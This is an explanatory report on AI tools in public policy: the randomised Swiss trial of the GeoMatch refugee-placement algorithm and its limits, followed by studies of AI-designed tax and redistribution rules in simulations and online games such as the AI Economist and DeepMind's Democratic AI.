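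At first, none of the three kinds of help made much difference on average. The researchers estimated that matching people to the right option raised employment by about 1 percentage point, a 20 per cent gain because so few of them found jobs. But after four months the cash grant had a sizeable effect on the Syrians' employment and earnings. The program based its assignments on whether people had a job six weeks after receiving help, so it could not account for this later benefit. Eva received test results in two days, and an infection found at the border was close to what the government wanted to measure. An employment programme that waits four months for each result will learn slowly, but one that uses an earlier result may favour the wrong kind of help.

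## Placing refugees where they are likely to find work

The jobs programme in Jordan measured success by whether people had work after six weeks. GeoMatch, a tool for placing refugees in Switzerland, aims to improve employment over three years, which is closer to what a government wants but takes far longer to observe. The Immigration Policy Lab, a research group at Stanford University and ETH Zurich, built it. The Swiss asylum agency, the State Secretariat for Migration (SEM), tested it from January 2020 to June 2023 in the first randomised trial of an algorithm for placing refugees. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* that refugees spent about 10 per cent more time in work when GeoMatch had recommended where to send them.

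Placement matters in Switzerland because officials assign each refugee to one of the country's 26 cantons, or states, and the law restricts moving to another. Earlier research found that refugees' employment over the first five years more than doubles when they are placed on the side of the German–French language border where people speak a language they know. Yet the usual procedure ignores job prospects. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to test algorithmic asylum placement* described it as random distribution under quotas.

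### Predicting, then assigning

GeoMatch first predicts the share of the next 36 months that each refugee would spend employed in each canton. It has a separate model for every canton, trained on the records of people who arrived earlier. The models use gender, age, marital status, family size, date of arrival, nationality and native language. They don't use education, work experience or knowledge of a Swiss language, because the government's register doesn't contain them. For a family, GeoMatch averages the predictions for the adults.

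It then assigns refugees to cantons. Places are limited, so not everyone can go to the canton where they are most likely to find work. Suppose Zurich and Geneva have one place each, and the models estimate these chances of having a job for two refugees (the numbers are invented).

| | Zurich | Geneva |
|---|---|---|
| Refugee A | 50% | 45% |
| Refugee B | 45% | 20% |

If A goes to Zurich, the better canton for A, then B has to go to Geneva, and the two can expect 0.7 jobs between them. If they swap, they can expect 0.9. A loses 5 percentage points so that B can gain 25. With many refugees and cantons, the problem is

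$$\max_{x} \; \sum_{i}\sum_{c} p_{ic}\,x_{ic} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c} x_{ic} = 1, \quad \sum_{i \in g} x_{ic} \le q_{gc}$$

Here *p<sub>ic</sub>* is the predicted employment of case *i* in canton *c*, and *x<sub>ic</sub>* is 1 if the case goes there and 0 otherwise. A case is one person, or a family whom officials place together. The first constraint assigns each case to exactly one canton. The second limits the number of cases from origin group *g* in canton *c* to *q<sub>gc</sub>*, the number of places the canton has for that group.

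Swiss quotas divide asylum seekers among the cantons roughly by population, so Zurich takes 179 of every 1,000 and the smallest canton, Appenzell Innerrhoden, takes 2. Officials also had to spread each nationality across the cantons in the same proportions. GeoMatch could therefore change only which people of each nationality went to which canton. It couldn't send more people to cantons with plenty of jobs, or gather Afghans where other Afghans had done well.

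Refugees also arrive one at a time. When A needs a canton, B may not have reached Switzerland yet. GeoMatch therefore simulates the people likely to arrive later and recommends the canton that least disrupts the best plan for everyone. If the simulations contain many people like B, who do much better in Zurich than anywhere else, it recommends Geneva for A and keeps the Zurich place free.

### How the trial worked

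The trial covered people who had gone through the fast-track procedure, already had recognised refugee status or subsidiary protection (a lesser status), and were not tied to a particular canton by family, medical need or another rule. When an officer entered a case into the tool, the computer randomly assigned it to one of two groups. Half of the cases got GeoMatch's recommendation, and the other half got a canton drawn at random from those with a free place, which approximated the usual procedure.

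The comparison is unusually well controlled for two reasons. Neither the officers nor the refugees knew which method had picked the canton, and the officers saw the same screen either way. The researchers also split the places into two identical sets, one for each group. Otherwise, GeoMatch could have assigned its group to the best places and left the rest to the comparison group, exaggerating its benefit. Each canton received almost exactly the same share of both groups, so any gain had to come from better matches.

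Employment data came from employers' reports to the government, so nobody who knew about the trial had to judge whether a refugee was working. The researchers analysed the first 2,000 cases with complete records, 1,001 of them in the GeoMatch group. The 2,000 cases included 2,156 adults, with an average age of 28. Of these adults, 16 per cent were women, and more than half came from Afghanistan.

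The researchers registered their analysis plan in March 2023, more than three years after the trial began but before they received any employment data. They could therefore have adjusted the plan to the pandemic, but not to the results.

### What it found

The main planned outcome was the share of months in which refugees were employed over three years. It was 22.3 per cent in the comparison group. The intention-to-treat effect of GeoMatch was an increase of 2.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 4.33). Refugees in the GeoMatch group worked for about 8.8 of the 36 months, compared with 8.0 in the comparison group.

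| Outcome | Comparison group | Gain with GeoMatch, in points | 95% interval | Planned in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of months employed | 22.3% | 2.2 | 0.05 to 4.3 | Yes |
| Any adult worked at some point in three years | 60.9% | 2.3 | −1.6 to 6.1 | Yes |
| Any adult employed in month 36 | 47.7% | 5.2 | 1.1 to 9.2 | No |
| Any adult kept one job for six months | 40.2% | 5.6 | 1.5 to 9.6 | No |
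| Share of months employed, 2022 and 2023 cases only | 22.3% | 3.9 | 1.1 to 6.7 | No |

The gain in month 36 is larger than the main result partly because few refugees in either group worked in the first year, which pulls down the three-year average. Employment was nearly the same in both groups for about a year, then a gap opened that was still widening when the data ended. The month-36 figure also counts a family as employed if any adult in it has a job. When adults are counted individually, the gain in that month was 4.6 points.

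The main result is statistically fragile. If the true effect is exactly 2.2 points, an identical trial would have only about an even chance of finding a significant result. When the researchers gave equal weight to each adult instead of each case, the estimate fell to 1.95 points and its interval included zero. But the case-level estimate doesn't depend on a favourable choice of adjustments, since it stayed between 2.2 and 2.4 points when they adjusted for different facts about the refugees or made no adjustment.

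The most impressive results in the table come from analyses that nobody planned in advance. Researchers who can choose among many outcomes and subgroups will often find some that look good by chance. But job duration and employment in month 36 are natural outcomes to check, and both come from the same records as the main outcome. The gains in both make it more likely that the effect is real, though their exact sizes are less trustworthy.

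### Did the pandemic hide a larger effect?

GeoMatch had no detectable effect for refugees placed in 2020 and 2021. The gain came from those placed in 2022 and 2023. Bansak and colleagues think the pandemic explains the difference, because the models were trained on data from a time when restaurants and hotels were open. Many refugees find their first jobs there, and those jobs largely disappeared for a time.

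The study's best evidence comes from comparing GeoMatch's predictions with results. In both periods, GeoMatch sent people to cantons it ranked highly. In the first period, refugees in its top-ranked cantons worked no more than those in cantons it ranked somewhat lower, but in the second they worked more. The study's plan also included a warning that models trained before the pandemic might do badly, although it didn't specify a comparison between years.

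This explanation is plausible but uncertain. The estimated effect was 4.6 points larger in the later period, but the difference is statistically significant only if the researchers adjust for the refugees' characteristics. A government should probably expect GeoMatch to produce a benefit of between 2.2 and 3.9 points in an ordinary year. It should also expect the benefit to vanish when the labour market changes suddenly, and it wouldn't quickly find out that this had happened.

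The delay arises because GeoMatch learns from three-year outcomes. The team retrained the models with new data about every three months, leaving the method, the list of facts and the objective unchanged. But the first refugees GeoMatch placed, in January 2020, did not have complete records until the end of January 2023, five months before the trial ended. For most of the trial, retraining could therefore only add data on people who had arrived before the trial began. GeoMatch had almost no chance to learn from its own recommendations, although Swissinfo had described it as continuously learning from the success of new arrivals.

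GeoMatch also doesn't choose cantons to gather data about them, whereas Eva chose some travellers to test for that purpose. During the trial, the randomly placed comparison group supplied this kind of data. To keep getting it after a wider rollout, Switzerland would need to continue placing some refugees at random.

### Why earlier estimates were higher

Before the trial, the evidence for GeoMatch came from backtests, which use old records to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had placed past refugees. The Swiss backtest, published in 2018, predicted that employment in the third year would rise from 15 to 26 per cent. The most comparable figure from the trial is the gain of 4.6 percentage points in month 36, less than half the 11 points predicted.

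Backtests can overstate the gain when the same model chooses the canton and estimates the result, an error statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose a refugee has a 20 per cent chance of work in every canton, but the model's estimates range from 12 to 30 per cent because it has few records for each. The program picks the canton with the 30 per cent estimate and reports a gain of 10 percentage points, when the true gain is zero.

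Hamsa Bastani, one of Eva's designers, and her colleagues tested how large the error could be by simulating refugee data in which no placement could beat a random one (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026, *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*). The usual backtest still showed gains of about 60 per cent, similar to the 22 to 75 per cent that researchers had published for real refugees. Training one model to choose placements and a second to evaluate them doesn't reliably solve the problem, since both can make the same kind of mistake.

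GeoMatch's developers responded with a re-analysis of American records, *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). They used the weighting method from the Greek evaluation, which counts only refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them. With the original data, this method gave a gain of 14 points, compared with 13 from the old backtest. With newer data, it gave 4 points, compared with 8. The developers conclude that the winner's curse did not produce the original results. But the intervals for both new estimates include zero, and the interval for the newer data runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 16. Some of their other methods, which combine the weighting with the model's predictions, gave narrower intervals that exclude zero. The re-analysis makes it unlikely that the whole gain was an illusion,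 but establishing the size of the gain would require a trial.

The backtest may have shown a larger gain than the trial for reasons other than the winner's curse. It had no quotas for origin groups, placed a whole year's refugees at once and used more facts about them. For the 2022 and 2023 cases, the model predicted a gain of 3.0 points from the placements that officials made, and the measured gain was 3.9. It also predicted a gain for the pandemic years, but none appeared.

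### The limits of the comparison

GeoMatch did better than placement that was close to random. A trial against officers who tried to find each refugee a suitable labour market would have been a harder test, but nobody has run one. The Dane County algorithm was tested against a judge who already weighed the facts of each case, and it made no measurable difference. Swiss officers normally place people from their files, without meeting them, so the comparison with near-random placement was the relevant one for Switzerland. It is less relevant to countries where resettlement staff know both the families and the towns.

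The people who ran the trial also invented the method, like the teams that tested PredPol and Surtrac. They took no money from the Swiss government for the tool and declared no competing interests, but a good result could help their reputations. The blinding, the official records and the registered plan left them few ways to influence the main outcome. It would still be useful for an outside team to repeat the analysis, and researchers can apply to SEM for the data.

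Bansak and colleagues call the trial a conservative test, because a version with better data and fewer quotas should have a larger effect. They also used an early version of the method throughout to keep the treatment the same, even after developing better ones. The trial split the places in two, so GeoMatch could assign only half of the cases, and a larger pool would almost certainly allow more useful swaps. Their other arguments are reasonable but speculative, because nobody has tested the systems they describe.

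Competition for jobs could also reduce the benefit at national scale. Separate quotas stopped the trial's two groups from competing for places, but they could still compete for jobs. If a refugee whom GeoMatch sent to Lucerne took a kitchen job that someone in the comparison group would otherwise have had, the trial's results would show a gain even though total employment hadn't changed. This probably happened rarely, because the 2,000 cases were spread over the whole country and more than three years, but it would matter more if GeoMatch placed everyone.

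### Officers who accepted almost everything

GeoMatch was formally advisory because officers could reject any recommendation, but they placed 96.5 per cent of the GeoMatch group in the canton it recommended. In the comparison group, 8.5 per cent of cases ended up in the canton GeoMatch would have recommended, mostly by coincidence, so the trial raised that share by 88 percentage points. By contrast, Virginia's judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations against jail, and caseworkers in the jobseeker pilot largely ignored the software.

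The officers were just as willing to accept a canton that the computer had drawn at random, which they did 97.3 per cent of the time in the comparison group. Their approval of a recommendation was therefore not evidence that it would help someone find work. In 2020 and 2021, when GeoMatch's recommendations seem to have been no better than chance, officers followed them at least as often as they did later.

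The officers were not necessarily careless. Random placement was normal, so they had no reason to object to a random canton, and they had little information for choosing a better one. They had also screened the cases before the computer made any recommendation. The few overrides that they explained were often for family ties or medical needs that had come to light late.

The same agency's ordinary allocation software shows how much the screening mattered. It balances the cantons' quotas but has no information about employment or relatives in Switzerland. *Analyse des Algorithmus und seiner Nutzung zur Verteilung der Asylsuchenden* (Herrmann, Zogg and Lutz, 2024), a study for the Swiss parliament's evaluators, found that staff overrode or corrected 62 per cent of the software's proposals between March 2019 and June 2023, excluding those for Ukrainians with a special protection status. For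 families, the figure was 80 per cent. Staff made nearly half of the overrides either because people had relatives already in Switzerland or to place newborn babies in their mother's canton, as required.

Staff thus used their authority when they had a reason the software had not taken into account. The trial included only cases without such a reason, which covered about a third of the adults the agency was allocating through the fast-track procedure. For those people, the officers' main decision was whether to enter the case into the tool, and the program then effectively determined the canton. A minister who hears that officials "retain the final say" should ask how often they use it and what information they have that the program lacks.

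During the trial, the officers didn't know whether a recommendation was optimised or random. If they knew that every recommendation came from an algorithm with a record of success, they might override it even less often, including when the labour market had changed and the algorithm no longer worked.

### Employment and refugees' own wishes

SEM chose employment as the objective. Employment is a fairly good proxy for how well a refugee's new life is going, because work brings income, contact with local people and practice in the language, and employers report it every month. But the register doesn't include wages, so a badly paid part-time job counts the same as a good one. The measure also leaves out whether someone is lonely, can see a doctor or lives near friends.

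Bansak and colleagues estimate that each extra month of work benefits the state by 1,950 Swiss francs through lower support payments and higher tax revenue. GeoMatch gave each adult about 0.7 extra months of work, worth roughly 1,365 francs, for an assumed running cost of 50 francs. That is a return of about 27 to 1, excluding the cost of developing the tool. The largest part of the saving is a federal payment of 1,500 francs a month, which generally ends when a refugee aged 25 or over finds a job but continues for younger refugees. For someone under 25, the saving would be closer to 315 francs, about six times the running cost. These figures are uncertain because the interval around the 0.7-month estimate includes zero.

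GeoMatch is cheap compared with the alternatives. A Danish reform that added about 430 hours of language teaching raised employment by 4.2 percentage points, close to GeoMatch's 4.6 points in month 36. But the Danish figure is an average over 18 years, and nobody yet knows how GeoMatch's effect changes after three years.

The most serious objection to optimising for employment is that nobody asked the refugees what they wanted. Swiss officials disregard preferences except in narrow cases such as close family ties or health needs, so having a cousin or an old friend in Lausanne doesn't normally count. GeoMatch worked within those rules. Stanford's ethics board also waived informed consent, because the trial changed only a routine administrative decision and used official records. *Enabling Trade-offs in Machine Learning-based Matching for Refugee Resettlement* (2022) cites Will Jones and Alexander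 Teytelboym's argument that systems which ignore families' preferences disempower refugees, and that giving people a say could improve their wellbeing.

The trial cannot test this. Only about 5 per cent of cases had anyone living outside their first canton within three years, with no clear difference between the groups. But the law largely prevents refugees from moving freely, so these figures are not reassuring.

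The paper proposes methods that let officials decide how much weight to give refugees' preferences. In the earlier example, suppose that A strongly wants to live in Zurich and B doesn't mind. Sending A to Geneva adds 0.2 expected jobs, so an official would let A have Zurich only if they valued A's wish at more than that. Preferences and employment would still conflict, but the agency would have to state how much employment it was willing to give up to satisfy a preference.

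An American system goes further and leaves employment out of its objective. *Optimizing Sponsored Humanitarian Parole* (2023) describes RUTH, which the resettlement agency HIAS has used to match Ukrainians with American sponsors according to the refugees' preferences and the sponsors' priorities. The refugees wanted very different places, so their preferences were useful for matching them. The paper leaves to future research whether they later found more or better work.

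Two of GeoMatch's developers, Kirk Bansak and Jens Hainmueller, published a method with Avidit Acharya in 2022 that combines refugees' preferences with predicted outcomes, and the trial paper lists pursuing several objectives at once among the priorities for future trials. The developers also stress that the government has to place refugees somewhere anyway. That is a good argument against keeping random placement, which ignores both preferences and job prospects. It is a weaker argument against asking refugees where they want to live, because a country that has just invested in an employment algorithm may be less inclined to ask.

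### Who gains and who loses

Maximising total employment can also be unfair to individuals. Refugee A had a slightly worse chance of work so that B could have a much better one, and A never found out. People who would struggle to find a job anywhere may fare worst, because giving them whatever places remain does not lower total employment.

Bansak and colleagues looked for signs of this across the full range of results. Among the 2022 and 2023 cases, 34.4 per cent of the GeoMatch group had no work in three years, compared with 39.0 per cent of the comparison group. Employment was higher at almost every level, so the average didn't rise just because a few people did very well. The researchers argue that a refugee who didn't know their own circumstances in advance would prefer the odds under GeoMatch.

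This is a reasonable defence of the policy as a whole, but it can't show whether particular people lost. Results can be better at every level even if some individuals would have done better under the lottery. The researchers give no separate results for women or for each nationality, and with only about 350 women in the trial, an estimate for them would have been very imprecise. The quotas guaranteed each origin group the same mix of cantons with GeoMatch as without it, which gives some protection against reserving the best labour markets for one nationality. Elisabeth Paulson, another researcher on the trial, has worked on adding fairness between groups as a constraint, but the Swiss version didn't include it.

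### Annie MOORE and other countries

HIAS adopted a separate tool, Annie MOORE (Matching and Outcome Optimization for Refugee Empowerment), in 2017, before the Swiss trial began. According to *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (2021), the tool assigns refugees to American communities so that as many as possible find work soon after they arrive.

At first the software found the best plan for each batch of refugees without considering the next one, so it could fill a place that would have suited a later arrival better. The paper proposes comparing the value of using a place now with the value of saving it for someone who may come later in the year. The calculation has to keep families together and allow for uncertainty about how many refugees will arrive.

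Annie MOORE's objective gives quick feedback but, like the six-week measure in Jordan, it may miss later benefits. In the Swiss trial, the two groups looked almost the same after a year, so an evaluation that stopped there would have concluded that GeoMatch didn't work. Bansak and colleagues still suggest that future versions use earlier outcomes to update the models faster. To do this safely, they would need an early measure that predicts long-term employment better than a first job does.

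In the United States, staff at Lutheran Immigration and Refugee Service, now called Global Refuge, have used GeoMatch's recommendations since 2023, according to Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch*. The Netherlands and Canada have also run pilots. None of these countries has published a measured effect on employment, and neither GeoMatch's American version nor Annie MOORE has been through a randomised trial. The Swiss result is encouraging for these programmes, but it may not carry over, because each country has its own rules, data and labour market, and American placement may not have been as close to random as the Swiss comparison group's.

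### Has Switzerland adopted it?

Switzerland is not known to have adopted GeoMatch as routine procedure. The Immigration Policy Lab (2018) expected the pilot to start that autumn, but the first case came more than a year later. The trial's enrolment ended in June 2023. In 2024 the justice minister, Beat Jans, still described the algorithm as something that SEM had been testing, in a statement quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *IPL Algorithm for Refugee Integration* (2023, updated March 2024). The trial had no results yet, so he cited ETH Zurich's prediction that employment would rise significantly.

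In May 2025 the Swiss government agreed to work with the cantons to re-examine the criteria for distributing asylum seekers. A parliamentary commission had asked for this after reviewing the ordinary allocation system, which it judged positively overall. GeoMatch does not appear in the summary by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), *Federal Council adopts position on Council of States report* (2025). The government adopted its position more than a year before the trial's results came out, so it couldn't have considered them.

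## Tax and redistribution rules designed by AI in simulations and games

GeoMatch had to work within quotas that Swiss officials set. Since 2020, researchers have also tested AI systems that set the rules themselves for everyone in a small economy, which is either a simulation or an online game that people play for small sums of money.

### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), from the software company Salesforce, describes the best-known simulation. Four simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Skilled workers earn more for each house. Each worker is a program that learns by trial and error to earn money without working too hard.

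Another program, the planner, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years, and the simulation shares out the revenue equally. The planner's objective is productivity, meaning the workers' total income, multiplied by equality, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person in a large group has nearly everything.

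The planner's taxes raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent compared with an untaxed economy. If the untaxed economy produced 1,000 coins with an equality of 0.40, its score (coins multiplied by equality) would be 400. With the planner's taxes, the score would be 890 × 0.588, or about 523. A planner that maximised productivity alone would probably have set no taxes.

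The workers and the planner learn at the same time, which makes learning unstable. If the planner tries very high taxes early on, workers may find that working isn't worth the effort and stop before they have learned to earn anything. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then introduced taxes with a ceiling that rose slowly from 10 to 100 per cent.

They compared the planner with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best tax rate on the next coin earned at income *z*:

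$$\tau(z) = \frac{1 - G(z)}{1 - G(z) + \alpha(z)\,e}$$

*G* is how much the government values an extra coin for people earning more than *z*, compared with an extra coin for an average person. *α* depends on how many people earn around *z* and how many earn more. The elasticity *e* is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep of each extra coin rises by 1 per cent. If *G* is 0.4, *α* is 1.5 and *e* is 0.4, the best rate is 50 per cent. If people respond more strongly, with an *e* of 1, the best rate falls to 29 per cent.

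The planner scored 16 per cent higher than Saez's formula on equality times productivity. A later version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), used whichever elasticity worked best for the formula, and the planner's gain was 12 per cent with four workers and 8.6 per cent with ten. This comparison still favours the planner, because Saez's formula doesn't maximise equality times productivity. The planner's gain was 8 per cent with four workers and only 2 per cent with ten on an objective closer to the formula's own, a sum of everyone's wellbeing that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

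The formula did worse partly because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, skilled builders who faced higher taxes bought less wood and stone. Prices then fell, and so did the incomes of the gatherers, whose own tax rate had not changed. In a very simple economy without trade, the planner and the formula produced nearly the same taxes, which is good evidence that the learning method works.

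The workers also learned to avoid tax. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins a year and 20 per cent above that. Someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, but someone who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays only 70. High earners in the simulation learned to alternate between high-income and low-income years. The planner still outscored the other tax systems, but the simulation gave workers no way to hide income.

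### Trying the taxes on people

Zheng and colleagues also tested the taxes on Americans recruited online, who played in groups of four and earned about $20 an hour. They turned off trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough. This removed the main way one player's taxes affect another's income. They also replaced the planner with a single fixed tax schedule taken from the simulations. The test therefore shows how one set of AI-designed taxes worked with human players, but not how well the planner would have adjusted taxes to their behaviour.

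In the first batch of games, with 58 people, the AI's taxes did about as well as Saez's on equality multiplied by productivity. The only alternative they significantly beat was having no taxes. In a second batch, they beat all three alternatives, including a version of the American federal income tax, but on a different measure, which gave more weight to the wellbeing of players who ended up with less.

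The researchers dropped 14 of the 125 games because the players produced under 1,000 coins in total, and attributed the low output to bad connections and inactive players. That is understandable, but if a tax schedule itself discouraged people from working, this rule would hide some of the damage. People also blocked each other's access to wood and stone or trapped other players in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

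Governments would struggle to win voters' support for the planner's taxes. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep mechanism design* that its rates exceeded 50 per cent at every income level and reached 80 per cent for people on lower incomes. Low earners still received more than they paid, because the revenue was shared equally, but they kept little of each extra coin they earned. Tacchetti and colleagues also point out that real people use rules of thumb and fear losses more than they value gains, so taxes that suit perfectly rational workers may not suit them. This is partly self-criticism, because David Parkes, who co-wrote the review, also helped to build the AI Economist.

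### A rule trained to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), a team at Google's AI company DeepMind trained a system to design whatever rule people would vote for, instead of choosing an objective such as equality times productivity. They used an investment game with four players and ten rounds. In each round, one player gets 10 coins and the other three each get the same smaller amount, such as 4 (in some games everyone gets 10). Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides it among the players.

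The researchers started with three rules that correspond to well-known political positions. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund in proportion to the share of their own coins each player contributed, so someone who gives 4 coins out of 4 gets twice as much as someone who gives 5 out of 10. If the rich player gives 5 coins and the others give all 4 of theirs, the fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the rules divide it as follows.

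| Rule | Rich player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under the egalitarian rule, a player who puts in a coin gets back only 0.4 of it, so contributions fall as the game goes on. The libertarian rule encourages everyone to contribute but preserves the inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in the example ends the round with 8.9 coins, including the 5 they kept, but would have had 10 if they had contributed nothing.

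Training an AI on live players would have been too slow and expensive. The researchers therefore used data from about 4,000 earlier participants to train neural networks that imitated how people play. They had also found that people's votes depended mostly on how much they got back relative to their starting coins. A virtual player's chance of voting for rule A over rule B was

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4\,(a - b)}}$$

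where *a* and *b* are the player's total payouts under each rule, divided by the coins the player gets each round. A player with 4 coins a round who gets 4 more in total under A than under B votes for A with a probability of 80 per cent. The AI tried out rules on these virtual players and learned to maximise their votes. The team then tested its rule on real people, used the new data to improve the virtual players, and trained the AI again.

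The AI-designed rule is close to the liberal egalitarian one, except that players who contribute less than about half of their coins get almost nothing back. The three main experiments had 4,776 participants. Those who voted played ten rounds under each of two rules and then chose between them.

| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66.2% |
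| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on purely rational virtual players | 421 of 736 | 57.2% |

The AI's rule also won 62.4 per cent of the votes in a smaller experiment against 61 people who had practised dividing the fund for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. Its narrowest win was over the liberal egalitarian rule, and when the three poorer players had only 2 coins each, it got 47.4 per cent, statistically a tie. The result is still fairly strong evidence about this game, because the samples were large and people had just tried both rules before voting, which voters in real elections can rarely do with tax policies.

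### What a majority vote leaves out

Koster and colleagues warn that their method could lead to a "tyranny of the majority", in which the many do well at the expense of the few. They think the danger was smaller in their game because most players were disadvantaged. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the AI's objective, much as laws do in a democracy.

When players started with unequal amounts, the rule trained on rational players gave nearly everything to the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. The rich player soon stopped contributing, so the fund shrank and everyone ended up worse off. The rich player was protected in this game because the majority needed that player's money. A minority with nothing to withhold, such as people who depend on a disability benefit, would not have this protection.

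Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to calling the method democratic. They describe it as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy also needs leaders, organisations that represent different groups, and debate in which people may change their minds. A system that counts votes treats preferences as fixed. The objection is mainly to the label, and the DeepMind researchers have largely accepted it. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several of those researchers, concede in their review that training on votes captures "only a limited version of democracy".

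### A common pool that can run out

For their next study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), the DeepMind team trained an AI to maximise the total that players took home from a shared resource, instead of the votes it won. The experiments had 4,952 participants. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, the AI decides how much to give each of four players, who keep some and return the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40 per cent. If the AI hands out all 200 units and the players return 143, the pool recovers to 200 and the players keep 57 between them. If they return much less, the pool shrinks, and if it reaches zero the game ends.

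Two simple rules failed in different ways. When the manager of the pool gave everyone an equal share, players kept too much and the pool usually ran out. When it gave shares in proportion to what each player had last returned, anyone who returned nothing got no further share and so could never return anything again. About 60 per cent of games under the second rule lasted all 40 rounds, but never with all four players still taking part.

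Under the AI, players took home about 150 per cent more than under the proportional rule, and the Gini coefficient was about 0.2 instead of nearly 0.4. About 65 per cent of games lasted to the end, more than half of them with all four players. The AI cut off players who returned nothing, typically for only one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to bring them back. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller.

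The researchers turned the second of these habits into a rule that people can understand:

$$\text{share}_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1 - w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

*R* is the size of the pool and *c<sub>i</sub>* is what player *i* returned in the last round. With 190 units in the pool, *w* is 0.32, so the manager divides about a third of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players returned. With 150 units, *w* is almost zero. In a direct test, this rule did as well as the AI and produced less inequality. Players later earned somewhat more in total under a retrained AI, but inequality was again higher than under the rule.

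Players preferred the simple rule and called it fairer and easier to understand. But players under the simple rule had an explanation of how it worked, while those under the AI learned only its goal, so the ratings may reflect the explanation as much as the rule. A government would still have good reason to prefer a rule that it can write into law and a court can check. Using AI to discover such a rule, then applying it without the AI, seems the most practical idea from this research.

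Researchers are also studying settings with more than one shared pool. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) examines whether a planner that controls only the allocations can keep people cooperating in networks where each person is also a local pool for their neighbours.

### Language models as the population

Training virtual players on human data takes thousands of participants. Language models may make it easier to simulate a population, because a researcher can describe a person and ask the model to act as them. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates up to 100 workers this way, with earning power matched to American census data. One worker is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes are "a punishment for success". The workers choose how many hours to work, and another language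 model, the planner, adjusts the tax rates once a simulated year.

Karten and colleagues state in their abstract that the planner improves on Saez's solutions, but their detailed results don't support this. With seven tax brackets, the planner raised their measure of social welfare by 93 per cent over current US rates, while a schedule they label Saez raised it by 114 per cent. They found that schedule by starting from the planner's taxes and searching for improvements, so it was very unlikely to do worse than the planner. The results support the more modest claim that the planner got fairly close to the best schedule they could find.

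The 93 per cent also depends heavily on the workers' opinions. The language model judges whether each worker is satisfied with their taxes, and a dissatisfied worker can lose half their wellbeing over one badly set bracket. The prompt's descriptions of the workers already include their views on tax, so the planner may have scored well partly by satisfying those views.

The researchers also let the workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off. Koster and colleagues warned about this tyranny of the majority. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell depending on how good the winner's taxes were.

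Karten and colleagues give little evidence that their simulated workers respond to taxes as people do. The census data make the workers' earning power realistic, but not their reactions to a change in tax rates, and the researchers report no comparison with real taxpayers. They cite earlier work in which language-model agents reproduced some important economic indicators, but a simulation can match such indicators for the wrong reasons. They also used a small model from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B. Newer models may imitate people better, but researchers would still have to check them against human behaviour.

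DeepMind's virtual players passed that kind of check. They predicted how long the common pool would last and how unequal the players would become, even under the simple rule, which was not in their training data. But that data came from people playing the same game under many different rules. A finance ministry has no such data, because nobody has lived under most of the tax systems it might consider.

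### From a game to a state

In one respect, these experiments come closer to optimisation-based governance than most real cases, because the AI set the central rule of a whole economy without anyone approving each decision. In DeepMind's studies, the researchers also retrained the AI on the results. But several features of the games make it doubtful that this approach would work for a country.

Players can do only what the game allows, while real taxpayers can also hide income, move abroad, hire accountants or campaign against the government. People could leave DeepMind's games, but the researchers excluded the games in which someone dropped out, about a tenth of the total in the common-pool study. When a real tax makes people leave a country, their departure is part of its effect. Participants also had no reason to mislead the AI about what they wanted. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that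 people may try to manipulate a system if they know it will learn from their behaviour. Companies and wealthy taxpayers would try, because billions would be at stake.

Mistakes in a game also do little harm. The AI Economist could test millions of tax systems on simulated workers, and DeepMind's participants played for a few pounds over half an hour. A ministry that experimented with bad tax rates would harm real households, and it might wait years to see the effects on saving or education, so it could not easily correct errors in its simulation by trying many policies on the public.

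Someone also has to choose the objective, as in Boston's argument over school hours. Salesforce's researchers chose equality multiplied by productivity, and a different choice would have produced different taxes. DeepMind's first study left more of the choice to the players, but the researchers still decided who could vote and that every vote would count equally. Under futarchy, elected representatives would define the measure of welfare, whereas the players in this study were unelected British and American internet users.

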